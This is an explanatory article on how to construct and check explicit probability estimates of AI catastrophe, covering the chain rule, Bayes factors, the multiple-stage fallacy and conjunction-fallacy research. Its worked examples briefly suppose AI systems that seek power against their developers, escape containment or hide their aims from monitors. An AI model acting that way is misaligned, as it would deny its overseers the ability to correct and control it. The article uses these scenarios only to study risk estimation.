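# Checking explicit probability estimates of AI risk: dependence, multiplied stages and double counting

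## What an explicit estimate of AI risk is and how its arithmetic works

P(doom) is a person's probability that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparably bad permanent outcome. Researchers, executives and forecasters all quote such numbers, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating them. People also differ on whether they count extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, and a percentage alone doesn't show which beliefs produced it. Published figures range from effectively zero, given by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, to 99%, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts to find out why they differ so much, and found that those least familiar with safety research were also the least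 worried.

An explicit estimate replaces a single percentage with several narrower probabilities and a rule for combining them. People do this partly to expose assumptions, including their own. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) admits that an earlier p(doom) came "mostly through vibes". Robins then worked through eleven claims and put a number on nearly all of them, so that critics could say which they rejected. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, split the question into four: whether technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, whether humanity bans it, whether its goals turn out to be harmless, and whether people can detect and disable dangerous systems.

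The other reason is to find out where two people disagree. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate p(doom) from the probabilities of four conditions. Transformative AI, which they define as AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans, must arrive, and it must take over the key decisions. In addition, either its goals conflict with human flourishing, or its goals start out fine but it cannot correct them later. If each condition has a probability of 0.5, p(doom) is 19%. If arrival is certain, takeover and conflicting goals each have a probability of 0.3, and the last condition stays at 0.5, p(doom) is 20%. Two people with these views would give almost the same estimate, but a sign that AI progress was stalling should lower the first person's estimate a good deal, whereas the second person has ruled out a stall.

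Breaking an estimate into parts lets other people see each part and argue with it, but the parts are still guesses. Robins, for example, gives an 80% chance that a good future follows once people have aligned superintelligent AI, and describes that figure as "based on nothing but vibes".

### Probabilities, odds and Bayes factors

The probabilities in estimates of AI risk are degrees of belief, because no one can measure how often AI ends civilizations. Someone who is 80% confident of a claim gives it a probability of 0.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) also uses degrees of belief for criminal trials, arguing that they suit unrepeatable events better than frequencies do. A person's degrees of belief must still be consistent with one another. In an example from the same encyclopedia's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person gives 0.75 to a claim and 0.30 to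 its negation. That person will pay $75 for a ticket that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that returns $100 if it is false. The two tickets cost $105 and return $100 in either case, so the person is certain to lose $5.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. P(A given B) equals P(A and B) divided by P(B). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American mortality in 2000. Of 275 million people alive on January 1, about 2.4 million died that year, or 0.87%. Of the 16.6 million aged 75 or over, 1.36 million died, so the probability of dying given that age was 8.2%. Reversing the order gives a different result, because the probability of being 75 or over given that one died was 57%.

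Rearranging the definition gives the chain rule, the first of the two rules on which explicit estimates rest:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

In the mortality figures, multiplying the probability of being 75 or over (0.060) by the probability of dying given that age (0.082) gives 0.0049, the share of Americans who were both 75 or over and died. Using the general death rate of 0.0087 instead would give 0.0005, more than nine times too low. Multiplying the overall probabilities of events works only when the events are independent, meaning that learning of one doesn't change the probability of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a Los Angeles robbery trial in which a mathematician multiplied the supposed frequencies of six features of the robbers, including a beard (1 in 10) and a mustache (1 in 4), and got one in 12 million. The jury convicted,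 but California's Supreme Court reversed the verdict in 1968, pointing out that nobody had shown the features to be independent, and men with beards often have mustaches.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so a horse with odds of 7 to 5 in its favor has a 7/12 chance of winning.

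Odds are useful because evidence acts on them by simple multiplication. The multiplier is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. This gives the second rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

"Prior" and "posterior" mean before and after taking the evidence into account. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, gives the example of a patient from a population with one sick person for every four healthy ones. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result has a Bayes factor of 3. It multiplies the odds of sickness by 3, from 1/4 to 3/4, which raises the probability from 20% to 43%.

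Suppose the patient takes a second test with the same error rates. The doctor may multiply the odds by 3 again only if the two results are conditionally independent, which means that once we know whether the claim is true, learning one result does not change the probability of the other. A second test that uses an unrelated method on a fresh sample could meet that condition, and the odds would then rise to 9/4, a probability of 69%. A second look at the same test strip would add no new evidence, so its Bayes factor is 1 and the probability stays at 43%.

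Even with the unrelated method, a first positive raises the chance of a second positive from 42% to 56%, because it makes sickness more likely. Conditional independence allows this link between the results but rules out any other, such as a contaminated sample that spoils both.

### The two common shapes

Most explicit estimates are either a chain of stages or a starting probability with adjustments. A stage is a condition that the estimate treats as necessary for the outcome. Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI is a well-known chain. Here is an invented one for the event that, by 2070, AI systems hold power that humans cannot take back:

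| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| A: developers build AI that can out-plan human institutions | 0.6 |
| B, given A: some of these systems seek power against their developers' wishes | 0.4 |
| C, given A and B: people fail to contain them | 0.25 |
| All three | 0.06 |

Each probability in the chain must assume that every earlier stage has already happened. The 0.25 is the chance of failure in a world where very capable systems exist and are seeking power, which may differ a lot from the chance one would name today. An author can easily count a stage twice by mistake. Suppose the author puts power-seeking at 24%, which already allows for the chance that nobody builds such systems (0.6 × 0.4). Multiplying by 0.6 again counts the first stage twice and lowers the final estimate from 6% to 3.6%. Poor conditioning of this kind is one part of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

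Each stage in a chain must also be necessary for the outcome, because the product covers only the route that passes through all of them. Growiec and Prettner therefore add the products for two routes. In the first, AI takes over with conflicting goals. In the second, its goals are good at the start, but it cannot correct them when circumstances change. If every condition has a probability of 0.5, the routes contribute 12.5% and 6.25%, so leaving out the second would omit a third of the total.

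A starting probability with adjustments uses the odds rule over and over. Take an invented 10% and three invented findings:

| Evidence | Bayes factor | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1/9 | 10% |
| AI models hide their aims from monitors in tests | 4 | 4/9 | 31% |
| An oversight method keeps working on larger models | 1/2 | 2/9 | 18% |
| Governments drop a planned safety treaty | 3 | 2/3 | 40% |

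In this kind of estimate, each Bayes factor must take the earlier evidence as given. Mortera and Dawid (2008) explain in *Probability and Evidence* that when new evidence arrives mid-trial, every probability in the formula must be conditional on what the court has already heard. So the factor of 1/2 should reflect how surprising the oversight result is to someone who already knows that models hide their aims. An author who judges each finding by itself and multiplies all the factors is assuming conditional independence, whether or not they say so.

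An estimate can combine these shapes. Robins gets 30.63% from eleven claims, then multiplies it by three adjustments: 0.75 because humanity has survived past predictions of its doom, 0.2 for the low estimates of superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions), and 0.6 for the apparent calm of AI developers and officials. The result is the 2.76% in the post's title. The adjustments reduce the estimate by a factor of about eleven, so anyone who finds the result too low or too high should probably examine them first, as a commenter on the post suggested.

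### What to write down before checking anything

For each number in an estimate, write down:

1. the event it refers to;
2. the date by which that event must happen;
3. what the number is conditional on;
4. whether it is a probability or an odds multiplier.

Checking the arithmetic is enough to catch some errors. Robins calls the three adjustments "Bayes factors" and multiplies the probability by them directly (0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6), but Bayes factors multiply odds. A probability of 0.3063 is odds of 0.44. The three factors reduce the odds to 0.040, which gives a corrected probability of 3.8%.

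The term "Bayes factor" does not by itself show whether a number should multiply odds or probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some writers use it for the probability of the evidence given the claim, divided by the probability of the evidence overall. That ratio does multiply probabilities. But Robins justifies the last adjustment by comparing a world where AI is safe with one where it is dangerous, so it should multiply odds. Multiplying a probability by such a factor causes little error when the probability is small and a large error when it is not. In the invented table above, the three factors multiply to 6, and multiplying the starting 10% by 6 would give 60% instead of 40%. A factor of 3 applied to a probability of 40% would give 120%.

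The conditions attached to an estimate are also easy to overlook. Growiec and Prettner distinguish p(doom) from p(doom) given transformative AI. If someone puts the second at 30% and the chance of transformative AI by the chosen date at 50%, then p(doom) by that date is 15%, assuming that less advanced AI poses no such risk. People call both numbers p(doom). Cappelen and colleagues add that a person choosing between safety strategies may care more about the probability of doom given each strategy than about the overall probability.

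Estimates of AI risk cover very different periods. Robins's estimate runs to 2040, Growiec and Prettner say that most people who quote a p(doom) have this century in mind, and Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years.

The choice of event can move the number as much as any argument about AI. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, has published separate figures for several outcomes, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out in parts. The table sorts them under two possible meanings of "doom", both within ten years of building powerful AI:

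| Outcome | Most humans die | Humanity's future irreversibly messed up |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover in which most humans die | 11% | 11% |
| Other AI takeovers | | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% | 9% |
| Some other permanent failure, such as a lasting dystopia | | 15% |
| Total | 20% | 46% |

Literal extinction can be no more likely, since it requires everyone to die. Half of the takeover risk comes from cases where humans lose control but most are still alive ten years later. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster commenting on Robins's post, reports a similar gap, with a p(doom) of 20–30% but less than 5% for literal extinction. Cappelen and colleagues define doom differently. They include the loss of meaningful choice over one's own life, but exclude a future in which AI holds political control and lets people live much as they like.

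The evidence behind an estimate can also concern a different event from the one being estimated. The superforecaster figure behind Robins's adjustment of 0.2 is an average of 0.12%, from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The forecasters were estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Wildeford, who took part in the study, remembered the question as one about literal extinction, but another commenter, Jeroen Willems, looked up the definition. A third commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that an AI could seize total power and still keep more than a million people alive. If the economy also stayed above the threshold, the study would not count that as a catastrophe, so the 0.12%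 is little evidence about a p(doom) that includes permanent loss of human control.

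## Checking a chain of stages that are multiplied together

When people estimate the probability of each stage in a chain, they must assume that every earlier stage has happened, which they find hard to do. They also list stages that the outcome doesn't need, and they avoid very high probabilities. These habits usually make the product too low, even when the multiplication is correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the AI safety organization Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named this the multiple-stage fallacy in March 2016. An earlier name was the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because people who make the mistake often believe they are avoiding the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone.

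### Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by Nate Silver, who ran the data journalism site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. They were a free-for-all among the candidates, a period of heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame at the convention. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance of passing each stage. Multiplying six chances of 50% gives 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's overall chance at 2%.

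When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, gave him a 74% chance of the nomination. Silver's 50% for each of the two remaining stages implied only 25% (0.5 × 0.5). Yudkowsky accepted that a low starting figure might have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people, and objected mainly to the 25%. If Silver had kept 50% for each of the first four stages but given the last two a joint probability of 74%, his forecast would have been 4.6%, more than double his original figure.

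Silver published a post-mortem that May. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes his admission that the early forecasts did not come from a statistical model. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a thread on the forum MetaFilter, quotes his view that 2% or 5% was too low but that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. A fairly small increase at each stage would have been enough, because six stages at 70% give 12%. Morris (2016) noted in Fortune that Silver still gave Trump only 12 or 13% in early January. No state had voted yet, so at least four stages remained. At 50% each, they would have given 6% at most, so Silver had evidently raised some of the numbers by then.

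### Failing to update on earlier stages

Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had estimated the spring contests by picturing the race as it looked in August. Silver should have estimated the chance of accumulating delegates by assuming that Trump had already survived months of scrutiny and beaten most of the field. Even people who know to assume the earlier stages succeeded may not do it well. Yudkowsky suggested that we change our minds much less when we imagine a surprising success than when we actually see one.

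The change can be large when the stages have a shared cause, meaning an underlying fact that raises or lowers the probabilities of several stages together. Suppose a catastrophe requires five stages, and the probability of each depends on how hard it is to align AI, that is, to give it the goals its developers intend. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance we live in a "hard" world, where each stage has a 90% chance, and a 50% chance we live in an "easy" world, where each has a 30% chance. Within either world, the stages are independent.

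Taken alone, each stage has a probability of 60%, the average of 90% and 30%. Multiplying 60% by itself five times gives 7.8%. To get the right answer, calculate the product in each world and then average:

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ = 0.295 + 0.001 = 29.6%

The chain rule gives the same figure if the author correctly updates the probability of the hard world after each stage. Each stage is three times as likely to happen in the hard world as in the easy one, so each one that happens is evidence for the hard world with a Bayes factor of 3.

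| Stage | Chance of a hard world, given the earlier stages | Chance of this stage, given the earlier stages | Product so far | Product if every stage stays at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% | 36% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 87.9% | 33.2% | 13.0% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 89.3% | 29.6% | 7.8% |

After four stages, the probability of the fifth is 89%. A reader who saw only that number might well call it overconfident, because the author began by thinking an easy world just as likely.

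Partial updating doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the author knows the rule but, as Yudkowsky fears, moves each number only halfway from 60% to where it should be. The five probabilities are then 60%, 67.5%, 72%, 73.9% and 74.6%. Their product is 16%, little more than half the right answer, even though the author conditioned every stage on the earlier ones.

Updating on earlier stages can also lower a later stage's probability. If AI systems openly try to seize power, governments may become more willing to shut them down, so the chance of losing control might then be lower than the author first estimated. Using the unconditional probability would make the product too high. An author therefore can't correct for this error by raising every later probability, and has to work out what each earlier stage would change.

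### Treating optional stages as necessary

Multiplying the stages of a chain gives too low a probability when there is another way to reach the outcome or one of the later stages. Yudkowsky didn't think this error had played a critical role in Silver's forecast, but reported seeing it often elsewhere.

A quick way to test a stage is to suppose it is false and ask whether the outcome could still occur. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this test to an estimate by Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%. One stage in that estimate is that AI ends up with goals that conflict with humanity's. Harms pointed out that people could also use an obedient AI to cause a catastrophe, and Bentham's Bulldog gave misuse a separate 8%. The 2.6% is therefore reasonable as an estimate of misalignment risk but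 would be far too low as a p(doom) from all causes. The test alone does not show how much risk the other routes add, because routes can overlap.

### Giving middling numbers by habit

People tend to choose probabilities that are neither very high nor very low. In a long chain this habit largely determines the result:

| Probability given to every stage | 3 stages | 5 stages | 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
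| 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |

Five stages at 80% each give a total probability of 33%, and ten give 11%. Splitting each of the five stages in two shouldn't change the total, so each of the ten new stages would need a probability of about 89%. But someone who gave the longer stages 80% will often give the shorter ones 80% too. If an event's true probability is 90%, the stages of a ten-stage chain need to average about 99%.

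Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this. The market's 74% for Trump implied something like a 90% chance of accumulating enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning at the convention. Without a market to cite, a forecaster who wrote down 90% would have been told that things people are 90% sure of often don't happen. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that overconfidence worried them much more than underconfidence. Another replied that this kind of reasoning produces overconfidence. The reply seems right about the final number, because someone who out of modesty never gives a stage more than 80% will, after ten stages, be at least 89% sure that the event won't happen.

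Yudkowsky adds that a skeptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages. The same method can make catastrophe look likely if the stages are things that must go right. Harms imagines someone who divides humanity's survival over the next hundred years into one stage per year and gives each a 99% chance because that feels reasonable. This makes the chance of surviving the whole century 37% and the chance of doom 63%. But nobody has any particular knowledge about 2093, and the estimate for that year ought to depend on what we would have learned from surviving the 67 years before it. A reader should therefore check whether the author has divided up catastrophe, which tends to lower p(doom), or survival, which tends to raise it.

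### The defense of breaking an estimate into stages

Besides listing errors, Yudkowsky recommended that nobody reason this way. His post's "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that someone frozen after death is later revived. Kaufman replied to each charge in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

A footnote in his original post explained that his probabilities were already conditional. For example, he gave a low probability to the worry that simulating a revived person's brain would cost too much, because a world that had got that far would very probably have cheap and powerful computers. He used a single chain because he saw only one main route to revival, scanning the brain and running it on a computer. He put the chance of physical revival at under 0.1% because the chemicals that protect the tissue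 during freezing are so toxic. He accepted part of the complaint about middling numbers. His first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, and he had since reduced them. He also wasn't hoping for a low answer, and before building the model he set a probability above which he would sign up for cryonics.

Kaufman agreed that it is very hard to imagine having seen several surprising successes, and called this a reason to take such estimates less seriously. An anonymous commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how the problem could affect even Kaufman's careful estimate for cryonics. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen well and kept frozen. If that did happen, one possible explanation is that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. Such an industry would also be more likely to develop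 the technology for revival, so most of the later chances of failure should be lower. The model had about thirty probabilities, and the commenter doubted that anyone could make all these adjustments.

Kaufman argues that a person guessing at something large and uncertain has little to go on, and that listing the steps makes them think about what has to happen. His example is a conversion funnel, in which a company estimates how many people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, opening an account and paying. In his experience, estimating each step works a lot better than guessing the overall rate. This supports the method, but a company can measure what share of the people who reached the payment page went on to pay. That share is already a conditional probability, because it covers only people who completed the earlier steps. Someone estimating AI risk has no such data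 and has to imagine that the earlier stages have happened.

A commenter on Kaufman's reply who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used this method all the time. That counts against a blanket ban, though it doesn't show that the method is accurate for chains of unobserved stages. Experiments on how people judge combined events give better evidence, but their results are mixed. Kaufman asked for more examples of successes and failures, since Yudkowsky had given only two. Silver's forecast is famous because it failed, so it doesn't show how often such chains fail.

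Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends the math behind multiplying stages. He jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule itself is false. Byrnes agrees that Yudkowsky identified real errors, namely treating optional stages as required and failing to condition each stage properly on the earlier ones. But he thinks readers have too often remembered the name and skipped the explanation. A critic who says that an estimate "commits the multiple-stage fallacy" also needs to identify a stage that isn't necessary, or a probability that would change if the earlier stages had happened.

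An author's assurance isn't enough either. Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and wrote, "I'm explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages." The estimate gives a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, and then four further probabilities:

- a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them;
- a 30% chance that more sophisticated methods fail too;
- a 40% chance that people don't shut the systems down after a near miss;
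- an 80% chance that AI is then able to kill or disempower everyone.

Multiplying the stages' probabilities gives 2.6%. Harms answers that saying you have conditioned on the earlier stages does not remove the danger, and objects to Bentham's Bulldog taking "the outside view on each step". Someone who relies on a general sense that any step in a controversial argument is uncertain will give every stage much the same probability, whatever happened in the earlier stages.

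The 30% for the sophisticated methods applies to a world in which ordinary training has already failed. An author who expected that training to succeed should take its failure as evidence that alignment is harder than they thought. If this evidence raised the third number from 30% to 50% and the fourth from 40% to 60%, the total would be 6.5%. These replacement numbers are only illustrations, and Bentham's Bulldog may already have made such an adjustment, but the words "given the other stages" don't make that clear.

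### How much weak updating matters

AronT (2023), in *Multiple stages of fallacy*, argues that most of the error in a chain usually comes from its conditional probabilities, because authors underestimate how closely the stages are connected and so update too little on the earlier stages being true. Critics often begin with the routes a chain leaves out, since the outcome could in theory occur even if some of the earlier stages were false. AronT thinks these routes add little, because a sensible author chooses stages that the outcome would very probably involve.

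The first of AronT's two reasons is that a person's guesses about different stages come from the same habits of thought. Someone who expects technology to advance in sudden jumps will probably think it more likely both that alignment is hard and that an AI could take over quickly. Someone who expects gradual change and doubts that alignment is hard can, when asked to assume that it is hard, accept this without revising their expectation of gradual change. Their probability of takeover then stays too low.

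The other reason is disagreement. People usually estimate p(doom) because someone else's estimate is much higher. If the early stages happen, that is evidence in favor of whoever gave them high probabilities, even if the person with the lower estimate can't follow the reasoning. AronT compares this to a trader who bets against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday, and loses each time. The trader should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing on Thursday. The reasons for the four trades may be unrelated, and the trader learns nothing about Boeing itself from the losses, but they suggest that the market predicts better than the trader does.

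Suppose, for example, that an author's own reasoning gives each of five stages a 50% chance, whatever happened earlier, so the product is 3.1%. A rival gives each stage 90%, for a product of 59%. If the author thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival's numbers are right, the joint probability is 0.2 × 59% + 0.8 × 3.1%, or 14%. If the first four stages then happened, the author's confidence in the rival's numbers should rise from 20% to 72%, and the author should give the fifth stage 79% instead of 50%, even without any new argument about that stage.

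This reasoning seems sound, but it is harder to apply than the trading analogy suggests. A market has a long public record, whereas a rival who gives high probabilities to untested claims about AI has little record on those claims. The result also depends heavily on the author's initial trust. If that trust is 2% instead of 20%, the joint probability is only 4.2%.

AronT doesn't have much data for the broader claim that weak updating is the main source of error. AronT cites correlations among the numbers that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave to different stages, but warns readers to put almost no trust in them. AronT also has seen no good evidence for the common assertion that chains give probabilities that are too low in practice, and is about 75% confident in the argument as a whole. The relative size of the two errors must vary between estimates. In the two-world example, ignoring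 the shared cause loses nearly three quarters of the true probability. In Growiec and Prettner's calculation with every condition at 0.5, leaving out the second route would lose a third.

### What the logical-induction result shows

AronT supports the argument with a mathematical result about ideal reasoners. The result uses *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which describes how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Each probability can be treated as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A logical inductor is a procedure that revises these prices daily so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

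Suppose that a fast procedure generates an endless list of statements, ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃ and so on, which are consistent with one another and with the axioms the inductor starts from. Let Pₙ be the inductor's probabilities on day n. AronT's result is that

Pₙ(ψₙ₊₁ given ψ₁, ψ₂, … and ψₙ) → 1 as n → ∞

Conditional on the first n statements being true, the inductor's probability for the next one gets close to 1 as n grows, even if its probability for each statement alone would be only moderate.

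The proof combines two theorems by Garrabrant and colleagues. The first is that a logical inductor that assumes one more statement from the list each day is still a logical inductor, but for a larger set of axioms that includes the whole list. The second is that a logical inductor learns to give high probabilities to any list of provable statements that a fast procedure can generate, often long before anyone could check the proofs. Every statement on the list is an axiom in the larger set, so it is provable from that set. The inductor therefore learns to give high probabilities to the statements the procedure generates, even without information about how the procedure works.

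Another of their theorems applies to theories with infinitely many axioms. A reasoner who gave each axiom an independent 50% chance would have to multiply these chances together and give the whole theory a probability of zero. But if the axioms are consistent and a computer can list them, a logical inductor's final probability that the first n are all true stays above some fixed positive number, however large n becomes.

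These theorems show that a reasoner can give middling probabilities to single claims and still be right to keep the probability of a long conjunction from shrinking to zero. But they describe what happens in the limit, so they don't show how much to update after four stages. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor still counts as one if its beliefs on any finite number of days are replaced with nonsense, so the result is compatible with any probability for a fifth stage. They also prove that there is no computable rule for working out in advance how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of a provable statement.

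The result also assumes that one simple procedure generates all the statements and that none of them contradicts the rest. The stages in an estimate of AI risk are a few separate claims about engineering, companies and governments. An author needs evidence about AI to determine whether one underlying fact connects these claims closely enough for the early ones to justify confidence in the later ones.

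### A procedure for checking a chain

The checks below use the invented chain from the previous section, in which developers build AI that can plan better than human institutions (A, 0.6), some of these systems seek power (B, 0.4), and people fail to contain them (C, 0.25). Multiplying the three probabilities gave 6%.

1. **Restate each condition in full.** Don't ask, "Will people fail to contain AI?" Ask, "Developers have built AI that can out-plan governments and companies, and some of these systems are seeking power against their developers' wishes. How likely are people to fail to contain them?" Write the sentence out for every stage, even when it becomes long. If the outcome could happen with one of the conditions false, mark that stage as optional.

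2. **Ask what kind of world would have produced the earlier stages.** Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, training methods are unreliable everywhere, power-seeking has a 64% chance and containment then fails 40% of the time. In the other, most methods work, power-seeking has a 16% chance and containment then fails 10% of the time. The average chance of power-seeking is 40%, as in the chain, and the average chance of failed containment is 25%. But power-seeking is four times as likely in the first world, so once it has happened, the chance of being in that world is 80%. The number for C should then be 34% (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%), which raises the total from 6% to 8.2%. How the earlier stages happened matters too. Byrnes points out that a team that has repeatedly fixed problems only after they occurred is less likely to prevent the next one in advance, whereas a team that has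 prevented every problem so far gives some reason for hope. "The team dealt with three problems" could describe either.

3. **Merge neighboring stages and compare.** Ask directly for the chance that, given A, AI systems both seek power and escape containment. The original chain implies 10% (0.4 × 0.25). If the direct answer is 20%, at least one of the three judgments is wrong. It is best to make the merged judgment before looking at the product, or to ask someone who hasn't seen it. Do the reverse as well, and divide a stage in two. If the total drops sharply, the number of stages is probably driving the result.

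4. **Estimate the complement.** A chain that gives a 6% chance of catastrophe also gives a 94% chance that the catastrophe doesn't happen. In this example the 94% consists of a 40% chance that nobody builds such AI, a 36% chance that people build it and it doesn't seek power, and an 18% chance that it seeks power and people contain it. Ask whether each of these is believable, and what would have to go right for it to happen. If a separate estimate of the chance of avoiding catastrophe comes to 70%, then 24% is unaccounted for. The author may have set some stage too low or left out a route.

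5. **Compare the result with a direct estimate.** Write down an overall probability before starting on the stages, and afterwards work out what would reconcile the two. Suppose the direct estimate was 20% and the author still believes the numbers for A and B. Their product is 24%, so C would have to be 83%. An author who finds 83% plausible on reflection has probably been too cautious about C. If it still seems far too high, the direct estimate was too high, or it included catastrophes that don't pass through all three stages.

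## Which way people err when they judge combined events

Comparing a chain of multiplied stages with a direct estimate helps only if the direct estimate is reliable. In experiments, people who directly estimate the probability that several events will all happen usually overestimate it. The multiple-stage fallacy makes estimates too low, so breaking a question into stages can correct the first bias but introduce the opposite one.

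### The conjunction fallacy

The probability that two events both happen can't exceed the probability of either one. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people's judgments follow this rule. They described Linda, a bright and outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and an active feminist. 85% chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

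Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman put other versions to new groups, partly to rule this out:

| Version | Share who rated the combination higher |
|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 85% |
| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 82% |
| Rate them, with "whether or not" she is a feminist added to the first | 57% |
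| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 56% |
| Rate them, after taking several statistics courses | 36% |

Wording and training affect how often people make the error, but over a third of the people with statistical training still made it. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, so these percentages don't measure how common it is in everyday judgment.

In July 1982 they also questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension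 together.

Each forecaster saw only one version. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the first group therefore can't have taken the question to mean a suspension without an invasion. But it also means that no individual forecaster contradicted themselves. The first group may not have considered that an invasion could lead to a suspension, in which case 0.14% may have been too low. The experiment shows that at least one group was wrong, but not which. A reader whose p(doom) rises after reading a detailed story of an AI takeover faces the same uncertainty, because the story may have revealed a real possibility or only made a familiar one easier to picture.

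The form of the question strongly affects how often people judge a combined event to be more likely than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second question. When students were asked instead how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made the error, and the rate was 11% among those who also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

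The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many supposed biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews the dispute and is sympathetic to Gigerenzer's approach, but much less so to the attempt to overturn the original findings. Researchers also disagree about why frequencies help. Tversky and Kahneman think that counting people makes it easier to see that one group contains the other. Another explanation is that "probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday speech, whereas a count has only one meaning.

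Either explanation gives an author some reason to ask, "In how many of 1,000 possible futures does this happen?" But the students pictured a group of real men, so their results don't show that counting imaginary futures works as well.

### Compound bets

The error also occurs when no story makes the combination seem plausible. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between gambles on single events and gambles on series of events. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman's survey of such biases, describes three of these bets, which involve drawing marbles from a bag and putting each one back after it is drawn.

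| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred to bet on seven reds in a row over the single draw, and on the single draw over at least one red in seven. The correct order is the reverse. Bar-Hillel concluded that people's estimates stay too close to the probability of each component, so people overrate conjunctions (every event must happen) and underrate disjunctions (at least one event must happen). The bets have nearly equal chances, so these choices show the direction of the error but not its size.

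A direct estimate of AI risk can therefore be too high or too low. People will tend to overestimate the risk if they think catastrophe requires seven things to go wrong, and to underestimate it if they think any one of seven failures would be enough. In the second case, if the failures are independent and each has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 52%.

Tversky and Kahneman report that people generally give "A and B" a higher probability than the product of their own estimates for B and for A given B. This affects the check of merging neighboring stages. In the earlier example, where the chain implied 10% and the direct judgment was 20%, the 20% may be too high for this reason. The author should look for a reason to change one of the figures rather than simply adopt the higher one. There is also no standard correction. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*,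 compared repeated and one-off events, with and without causal links, and concluded that people use different strategies in different situations.

### Listing the ways an event can happen

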